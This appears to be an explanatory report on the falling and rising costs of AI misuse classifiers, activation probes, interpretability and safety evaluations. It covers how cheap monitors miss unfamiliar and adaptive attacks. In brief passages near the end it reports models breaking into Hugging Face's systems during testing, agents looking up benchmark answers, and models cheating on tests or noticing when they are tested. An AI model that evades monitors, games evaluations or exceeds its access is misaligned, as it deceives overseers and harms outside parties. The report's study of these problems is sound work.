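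The developer sets the threshold for blocking. A low threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent questions, which frustrates customers. The classifier also takes computing power to run and staff time to build and update. A weaker classifier uses less computing power, so a lower cost is progress only if the classifier still catches as much misuse and blocks no more innocent questions.

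### How Anthropic cut its computing costs

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a model writes according to a list of rules called a constitution. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most dangerous chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of testing but refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power.

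An updated version was more practical. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, or about one in 260.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three successors to the original design. The first used a single classifier to read the request and the answer together. Testers found serious failures about half as often as before, but it cost 50% more to run because a larger model now had to check the answers.

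The second successor was a cascade. A cheap classifier screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate and expensive one. The average cost of checking an exchange is:

C = C₁ + f × C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the first and second classifiers, and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The first classifier can also be overcautious, because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

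This system was 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier. But a threefold saving came from using a newer model for the expensive classifier, so the cascade design contributed only about a factor of two.

The third successor replaced the cheap classifier with an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal signals while it runs. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic, so the average cost falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, another eightfold saving.

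| System | Relative computing cost | Approximate extra computing | Serious failures per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 24% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 150 | 36% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 7% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.8% | 5 | 0.050% |

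The figures in the extra-computing column are the original 23.7% multiplied by each system's relative computing use. They are approximate because the systems guarded different Claude models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more computing. Anthropic puts the final system's figure at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The researchers report a total reduction of about 40-fold, measured from the system that used the most computing. Measured from the original design, the reduction is about 29-fold.

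Most of the fall in refusals must have come from something other than the three new designs, perhaps a different threshold. Anthropic compares the final rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, a drop of 87%, but the rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe. Its 0.05% comes from a month-long trial in December 2025, in which the system recorded what it would have refused but blocked no one.

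Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If it were as reliable as the earlier cascade, we would expect 1.7 failures, and the testers would find one or none almost half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the final system is more reliable than the cascade, but it gives no sign that the savings made it less reliable.

Cascades can also make expensive checks affordable. A check that costs 100 times as much as the answer adds only 10% to the total cost if the developer uses it on one answer in a thousand. This approach depends on the cheap first stage flagging the right answers to check.

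### Why a probe costs almost nothing

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model needs them to choose its next words and normally discards them afterwards. These numbers tend to differ between harmful and harmless exchanges, so a small classifier can learn to tell the two apart. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = σ(w·a + b)

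Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Both w and b are learned from labelled examples. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

A probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use the example of a Google model with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe that reads all of them needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. The classifier has to process the text from scratch, while the probe uses activations the main model has already computed.

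Scores for single tokens are unreliable, so the researchers averaged them over 16 tokens during training and used a running average afterwards, which makes one odd word less likely to trigger a false alarm. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly. To avoid teaching the probe that these openings were harmful, the researchers gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores.

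The idea came from earlier work at Anthropic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a linear probe could match the performance of a separate classifier about 2% of the main model's size. Retraining only the main model's last layer to detect misuse added about 4% to computing costs and worked slightly better than a separate classifier that added 25%. These percentages are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential.

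Academic researchers have found similar savings with models that anyone can download. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached a probe with 35 million parameters to a small Llama model. On a large set of test prompts, the probe had an F1 score of 88.6 out of 100, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, a separate classifier with 7 billion parameters. The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

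Developers can also vary how much checking a probe does on each input. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe and adds terms that capture how activations combine. The system computes these terms only if the simpler score is borderline, so it does little work on obvious cases. On average, this was about as accurate as computing every term and took little more computation than the linear probe alone.

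### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary security work, which often involves looking for the same weaknesses.

The researchers' selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each request. Its error rate was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite. These rates weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a low rate mostly reflects few false alarms. The researchers also built a cascade that used Flash only when the probe was uncertain. Its error rate was slightly lower than that of Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost,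 though the difference in error rate could be due to chance.

Long inputs were the main difficulty. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a short harmful request in a very long document barely changes the result, and the probe missed 99% of such requests. Training another type of probe on long documents largely solved the problem but made training 22 times more expensive. The researchers then designed a probe that looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text. It missed only 3%, despite being trained on short inputs alone.

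The team also used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, to search for better probe designs. One of its designs performed about as well as the researchers' own best. AI may therefore reduce the cost of developing these tools as well as running them.

### Which developers use these tools

At least three leading developers screen their traffic with classifiers or probes. Anthropic first released models with its biological weapons classifiers in May 2025, about seven months before the trial of its cheapest system, so it didn't wait for the cost to fall to 1%. It now runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models, according to its support pages. Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini.

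OpenAI uses a two-stage system in products including GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Small, fast classifiers first flag content on sensitive topics such as biology and self-harm. A model called Safety Reasoner then checks the flagged content against OpenAI's written policies. In some launches, this reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). This adds up to 19% to the computing power used for everything else, which is close to the overhead of Anthropic's original system.

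OpenAI often launches products with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The cost of checking can therefore rise again whenever a new product brings new risks, even if it is falling for familiar products.

Other developers can get classifiers for free. Meta offers Llama Guard, and OpenAI offers a version of Safety Reasoner called gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers still have to pay for the computing and choose the rules. Someone who downloads an AI model to run privately can leave the classifier out.

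When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used its classifiers to block many more requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry, because the new model was better at hacking and biology. The system passes these requests to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing to answer. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, saw it on roughly 8% of its benchmark tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

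We can't compare these figures directly with the earlier 0.05%, which counts single queries. If a session contained 20 queries, each equally likely to trigger the switch, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries, or five times the earlier rate. A weaker answer is also less annoying than a refusal. Still, the screening probably inconvenienced customers more than before, even though it used little computing power.

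Two months later, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work in which staff rewrote the rules in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. Fable 5 still couldn't help with most professional biology research, because questions about subjects such as virology and toxicology could serve either medicine or weapons, an ambiguity that cheaper computing doesn't resolve.

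Some customers also gave up privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. In November 2026 it began publicly testing a tool that looks for signs of such attacks while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

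### What the cheap tools miss

The cheapest classifiers tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested simple classifiers that run on ordinary processors and assess a prompt mainly by its words and letter patterns. The best of them matched a 2-billion-parameter model on familiar attack types at about a fifth of the cost. But when tested on attacks from sources not in their training data, the classifiers labelled 72% of them harmless with high confidence.

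Confident mistakes are especially harmful in a cascade. The second stage could have caught many of these attacks, but the first stage never passed them on. Sending 20% of the unfamiliar prompts to a stronger model raised the F1 score only from 43.5 to 57.3.

Probes have a milder version of the same problem. Meyoyan and Del Corro also tested a tiny probe with about 3,000 parameters. It scored 82.8 on the test prompts, compared with 88.6 for their large probe. When they moved both probes to a different collection of prompts, the tiny one scored 53.3 and the large one 72.9. A developer who tests only on familiar prompts may therefore think the cheaper probe is nearly as good.

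Google's selected probe missed 42% of a set of automatically generated attacks, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Unlike a solar panel, a classifier becomes less useful when people try to defeat it, so developers have to keep spending on updates just to maintain the same level of protection.

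Anthropic has added another cheap check that covers whole conversations. After each response, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation is harmful. The processed text is already in the model's memory, so the assessment requires only a few more tokens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

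On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those it had flagged as high priority. The comparison doesn't count misuse that both methods missed. The false-positive rate was 1%, so a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false flags. Reviewing them could take a lot of work, even if the detector is cheap to run.

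Even a cheap safety tool works only if it is switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on about 133 million exchanges between Claude and outside contractors who helped train and test it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious exchanges. About 50,000 people had this access, and many of the firms that hired them couldn't screen out even fairly unskilled attackers.

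Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Reading 133 million exchanges by hand would have been impractical, so cheap AI review made the investigation possible. But the low cost of the classifiers had not prevented the mistake, which went unnoticed for 11 months.

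### What interpretability costs

Probes grew partly out of interpretability research, but they answer only the question that their makers trained them on. Interpretability researchers also want to discover what is happening inside a model when they don't know what to look for. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features that people can try to understand. It works in two steps:

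f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

The first step turns the activations a into a much longer list of features f, and the function ReLU replaces any negative numbers with zero. The second step tries to rebuild the original activations, giving â. In a common version, training minimizes the following quantity:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes active features, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something fairly specific, such as a particular city or a mistake in code.

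Training sparse autoencoders for a whole model takes a lot of computing power and storage. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The company used about 15% as much computing power as it used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and it stored about 22 petabytes of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, it stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than a trillion parameters.

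The second collection covers more models, including larger ones, so we can't tell from these totals whether the cost per feature rose or fell. The totals do show that interpretability can require a large investment before anyone explains a single answer. Developers also generally have to train new autoencoders for each new model, whereas a solar manufacturer can sell millions of copies of one design.

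In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but it estimated that finding all the model's features with the same method would take much more computing power than training the model did.

Labelling features has become very cheap. A feature starts as an unexplained number, and researchers have to work out what it represents. In 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, described an automated method in which a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. The system then tests whether the description helps a model predict which other passages activate the same feature.

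EleutherAI estimated that using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small older model, would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $8,500 with its own, a 24-fold reduction. Switching to the cheaper Llama 3.1 cut the cost by a further factor of 6.5, to $1,300. The price per feature therefore fell from about 13 cents to less than a tenth of a cent.

Explaining a model's answer takes much more human work, because someone has to determine how the many features involved acted together. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that traces which features led Claude 3.5 Haiku to a particular answer. Software maps the connections between features. A researcher then groups related features, proposes an explanation and tests it by suppressing some features to see how the answer changes.

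Anthropic said that interpreting a map of how a model produced an answer took a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words, and gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. If each attempt takes three hours, a useful explanation takes about 12 hours on average. Explaining 1,000 answers would take about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work for one person. In May 2025, Anthropic helped to release free software for tracing other models. This saves other researchers some programming, but they still have to interpret the maps.

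Cheaper interpretability tools can be better for monitoring than expensive ones. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, and it decided to give sparse autoencoders less priority. For now, a developer that only wants to block known kinds of misuse has little reason to pay for the more detailed tools, which are more useful for finding unexpected problems.

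### Do safety tools have a learning curve?

The known costs don't yet establish a learning curve, which relates cost to cumulative production. For a classifier, the most natural measure of production is the total amount of text it has screened. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the costs of four systems but not how much text each has screened, so we can't calculate a learning rate from their results.

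The cost also changed very unevenly, rising by 50%, then falling by 81% and by another 87%. If the learning rate were 20%, the 29-fold saving from the original design would take about 15 doublings, or a 33,000-fold increase in cumulative use. That increase is possible because the original system had screened little text when Anthropic first tested it. But when cumulative use starts near zero, we can get almost any learning rate by choosing a slightly different starting point.

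Judging by their known causes, the savings seem to have come more from research than from production experience. Anthropic used a newer model, arranged its classifiers in a cascade and replaced one of them with a probe. Its researchers could have tried all three changes without first screening billions of exchanges. Published ideas also spread quickly between companies. Kramár and colleagues started with probe designs from earlier papers, including one by Anthropic's researchers, and improved on them.

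Experience with real users probably helped in other ways. The 85% reduction in biology requests sent to a weaker model came after weeks of public use, and Anthropic says stored traffic helps it find false positives. But Anthropic had deliberately made the first version too strict, so some of the reduction came from relaxing it as planned.

To look for a learning curve, researchers would need the cost of screening a million tokens with each version of a tool and the total number of tokens screened so far. Each version would have to catch the same share of misuse and have the same false alarm rate on the same test. Researchers should measure computing operations as well as dollars, since models in general are becoming cheaper to run. They would also need to update the test as attackers changed their methods, then run older classifiers on it to keep the comparison fair.

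With data covering many doublings at several companies, researchers could separate the effects of experience and time, as Lafond and colleagues did with wartime production. The most useful comparison would be between developers that started at about the same time but had very different amounts of traffic. If experience lowers costs, the busier developer's costs should fall faster, at least until it publishes its methods. For interpretability, researchers could record how many hours each explanation takes and check whether that number falls as they complete more.

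Who pays for the savings depends on what causes them. If classifiers get cheaper through use, someone has to run them while they are still expensive, just as early customers bought solar panels and batteries when prices were high. If most of the savings come from research, a company that adopts late can copy a published design and avoid much of the early cost, though it would still have to adapt the design to its own models and pay people to keep the rules and training data up to date.

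## Are AI safety evaluations getting cheaper?

Repeating an old test of an AI model has become much cheaper, but testing the newest models for new dangers has not. An evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, needs computing power, and the price of a given level of AI performance is falling roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. But the most capable models, known as frontier models, use so much more computing power than their predecessors that they still cost more to test. Existing tests also become too easy for them, so experts have to write harder ones and sometimes run trials with human volunteers.

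### The same score for less money

Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated what it cost to run three benchmarks on dozens of models between April 2024 and November 2025. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, AIME of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified of real software bugs. For each model, the researchers multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

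log P = β₀ + β₁ log(Y/(1 − Y)) + β₂t

Here P is the cost of running the benchmark, Y is the model's score as a fraction, and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ shows how quickly the cost changes among models with the same score. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, best-value models | 90% confidence range | Yearly fall in cost, all models |
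|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The best-value models are those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Someone who only wants a certain score would choose one of these, but a safety tester has to test whatever model a developer plans to release, so the slower trend for all models may be more relevant. The range for SWE-bench Verified includes 1, which would mean no change. This uncertainty matters because many tests for dangerous abilities look more like software work than an exam.

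Gundlach and colleagues also estimated where the savings came from. They looked separately at models that anyone can download and host, because competition stops providers from charging much more than these models cost to run. For GPQA-Diamond, their figures imply that better algorithms cut costs about 3.2-fold a year, better chips 1.4-fold and stronger competition 1.2-fold. As with classifiers, nobody has shown how much of the savings came from cumulative use.

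Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, though this estimate rests on only a handful of record-holders per benchmark. The cost rose because record-holders tend to be larger and they write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer.

The price of a given score can fall while the cost of testing the best model rises. Suppose that testing today's best model costs $100, the price of matching its score falls 5-fold a year, and the cost of testing whichever model is best triples each year. After one year, some model will match today's best score for $20, while testing the new best model will cost $300. After two years, someone who needs only today's level of ability will pay $4, and someone who has to test the best model will pay $900.

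Across all the models in the data, the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose. The average cost of SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

Falling prices also make testing more urgent. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that thorough and timely testing of frontier models could cost millions of dollars a year. He argues that without it we might not have warning of a new ability before it becomes cheap enough for many people to use, which happens soon after it appears. If the price falls 5-fold a year, a harmful task that costs $1,000 in computing today will cost $40 in two years.

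### What it costs to test an agent

An agent is a model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Each step requires at least one call to the model, so testing an agent costs far more than asking a model a question. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. That paid for 21,730 attempts at individual tasks, an average of just under $2 each.

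Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used the leaderboard's records to work out the cost of a full run, in which one agent attempts every task once:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Median cost per run | Highest cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer 165 questions that require web searches | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | Complete 300 tasks on websites | $276 | $1,610 |
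| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software bugs | $163 | $1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce the results of 45 research papers | $66 | $510 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle 50 airline customer requests | $22 | $180 |

These benchmarks measure general ability, not danger, but tests of abilities such as hacking also use agents and should cost a similar amount to run. The cost depends on both the model and the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Some testers could therefore save a lot by choosing a better scaffold.

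Routine software tests may not be getting more expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites June 2026 costs of $715 to $935 for running three recent models through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. That is less than $2 per task, against a median of $3.26 on the leaderboard's 50-task version. The agents differed, so this is weak evidence of a decline, but it is consistent with the flat trend that Gundlach and colleagues found.

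The cost rises again when a test has to be reliable. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so each test has to be run more than once. Hugging Face calculates that repeating the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000.

Safety testers may need many more repetitions than that, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. If an agent succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts on average, a tester needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. At $3.26 per attempt, this costs about $970 per task. At $32, the most that any agent on the leaderboard cost per software task, it costs almost $9,600.

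Longer tasks cost even more to evaluate. PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 AI research papers, costs about $9,500 per run. But testers can save money by using cheaper models as graders. Grading an attempt costs about $830 per paper with OpenAI's o1 and $66 with the smaller o3-mini. The grader only has to be good enough to apply the marking scheme, so grading can get cheaper as models of that ability do, even when the model being tested is the most expensive available.

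### Fewer tasks and shorter runs

Researchers have found large savings for tests made up of simple questions. Hugging Face cites work that cut the computing needed to run one large collection of benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in nearly the same order. Agent benchmarks start with far fewer tasks, and researchers have so far cut their cost by a factor of only about 2 to 3.5.

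Ndzomga's method drops the tasks that least distinguish one agent from another. If agents solve a task with probability p, the information it gives about their ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when half of them succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. Keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved removed 44–70% of the tasks, and the average correlation between rankings on the remaining tasks and rankings on the full benchmark stayed above 0.9. Absolute scores were predicted less accurately. For agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, even the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark explained only about 65% of the variation in full scores.

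A company choosing between agents mostly needs their ranking, but a safety tester needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous, which depends on its absolute ability. The method also discards tasks that nearly every earlier agent failed, where a new ability would first appear. Ndzomga himself advises against using it for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after a large jump in performance.

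Shi and colleagues instead stop individual attempts early. They trained two small programs on past attempts, one to detect likely successes and the other likely failures. If either program makes a prediction with high enough confidence, the attempt ends and that prediction is recorded as the result. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and changed agents' scores by 1.1 percentage points on average. Stopping attempts more readily removed 63% of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points.

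Across three benchmarks, the recommended settings saved roughly 13–26% of steps, but the errors tended to make the best agents look weaker, which is the worst kind of error for a safety test. On Toolathlon, the average agent's score fell by 0.9 points, and the top three agents' scores fell by 1.2 to 2.2. On SWE-bench Verified, the average score rose by 0.8 points, while the top three agents' scores all fell slightly. This may be because the programs learn to recognize failure from weaker agents, and a stronger agent can recover from a position where the weaker ones gave up.

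If the two methods worked as well together as they do separately, removing 58% of the tasks and 26% of the remaining steps would cut the bill to about 31% of its original size. This saving is useful but happens only once, so if the cost of testing the best model triples each year, the bill will be nearly back to its original size within about a year.

Testers could also share results instead of paying for the same evaluations twice. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe a shared database covering more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks. They estimate that repeating its evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sharing helps most with models that are already public. Developers can't use it to learn what an unreleased model will do, and testers often have to keep questions about weapons secret.

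### What a dangerous-capability evaluation costs

Computing is often a small part of the cost of testing whether a model is dangerous. RE-Bench, a test by the nonprofit METR of whether agents can do AI research, requires about $140 to $840 of rented computing per run, excluding model fees. To compare agents with people, METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours. Even at $50 an hour, that much work would cost about $28,000. METR can reuse the human results for later models, but only while the tasks remain hard enough to be informative.

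Computing can still become expensive if testers want to know what a determined user could achieve. The British government's AI Security Institute has run agents for millions of steps to study how much more they can do with extra computing. The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money, though it does much more than test models.

The expert work in evaluations gets more expensive as models become able to do longer tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do tasks so that it can measure how long they take a person. One attempt at a 160-hour task therefore costs at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks, with two people attempting each, would cost at least $800,000, and METR would have to find skilled programmers who were free for a month.

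Some tests also need expensive materials. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder hacking test in which models have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1–2 million, and each could lose its value as soon as the software's maker fixed it.

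Trials with people can show whether a model actually helps someone do harm. In an essay for METR (2026), an organiser of a biology trial describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. The AI users did better at some steps but were not significantly more likely to complete the three core tasks, which surprised many experts. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for more than a year.

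Building a good biology benchmark isn't always much cheaper than running a trial. The essay estimates $0.4 million for one leading benchmark and $2.9 million for another, while SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the usual range at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Once a benchmark is built, testers can run it on each new model for a fraction of the original cost, whereas a new trial needs new participants. But most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing several models at once adds little to the total.

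According to the METR essay, a lack of skilled staff, particularly people who can organise a trial, is a bigger obstacle than money. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes similar difficulties in a pilot study at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory had to insert DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a particular molecule. Even studies of this kind can take months to plan and run.

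Testers have the least time just before a release. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four new frontier models came out during the eight-week biology trial. In July 2026 some outside testers told Axios that their time with new models had shrunk from weeks to days. They often had to share one connection with other testers, and each tester's use was limited. Even a tester with a large budget can't run a thorough test if usage limits keep interrupting it.

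Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model, so outside testers depend on its goodwill. Even with good access, they may not be able to share what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but other testers can't build on the evidence that was removed.

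Dangerous models also have to be tested in secure environments. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the safety of its models, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As models get better at hacking, developers have to spend more to keep the tests themselves from causing harm.

### Why tests wear out

A low score on a safety test is reassuring, because a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses probably can't guide a novice through making one. A high score is harder to interpret, because someone can know a lot about biology and still fail in the laboratory. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about their own specialties, so the benchmark could no longer help to rule out danger. Researchers then needed the $1.9 million trial to find out whether the knowledge was useful in practice.

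A finding that one model is safe may also not apply to more capable models, though a finding that it is dangerous usually will. SecureBio therefore suggests using trials to learn which benchmark questions predict real success, then asking new models those questions. The METR essay proposes two trials a year to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. If each cost as much as the first trial, the total would be $3.8 million a year, which several developers could share.

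Benchmarks also saturate, which means that they can no longer distinguish the top models (Akhtar and Reuel, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026). For example, frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much higher without cheating.

METR tried to avoid this problem by measuring how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model can complete. But this method needs some tasks that the model can't do. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a range of 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR had expanded its set of tasks only that January, yet a progress report from METR (2026) describes the new set as nearly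 saturated by February.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this decline with a simple model. A benchmark score s consists of the model's true ability q, a systematic error ξ and random noise ε, which matters more when the benchmark's validity B is low:

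s = q + ξ + ε/B

B = Σ ωⱼ φ(θⱼ − c)(1 − zⱼ)

Each question j has a weight ω and a difficulty θ, and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability, so questions that are much too easy or too hard add little. The last factor reduces a question's value if the question has leaked into training data or developers have otherwise prepared their models for it. This exposure, z, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). As c rises, a fixed set of questions becomes too easy and B falls. If B halves, the noise in the scores doubles.

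Writing replacement questions then gets more expensive, because few people can write questions that are hard for the best models. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises ever faster with difficulty, which is plausible, but they don't derive this from the history of benchmark costs. They also argue that private test makers will invest too little because, like early buyers of clean technology, they capture only part of the value they create.

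Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that some models cheat on tests and some have begun to notice when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass all of them, so testers have to spend effort making their tests look like normal use.

### Can AI write the tests?

AI has made it much cheaper to run tests and read the results. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual computers to cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. Their agents produced logs of about 2.5 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 60 years of full-time work to read, so they had a language model search the logs from four benchmarks. The search found agents looking up the answers online and using the wrong credit card to book flights. It also showed that one scaffold had access to test data, which made its results worthless.

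Other tools automate the conversations in a test. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software in which one AI model plays the user in invented situations, such as work at a company that is hiding a crime. Another model then reads the transcripts and flags bad behaviour. Researchers can try a new idea in minutes without writing and reading every conversation themselves, but they still have to choose the situations and check the results. Petri also looks for bad behaviour, which doesn't show whether a model could help to build a weapon.

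Writing good new tests has proved harder to automate. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is one organisation's judgement of the models available at the time, and models have often improved quickly at tasks they first failed. But for now, AI hasn't replaced the experts whose time makes new tests expensive.

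One AI company suggested that, to make EquiStamp's hacking test cheaper, the tester could let the model look for new flaws on the open internet instead of buying secret ones. This would save the $50,000 or more that each secret flaw costs, but the model would be probing other people's systems, so the public would bear some of the risk.

### Where the costs stop falling

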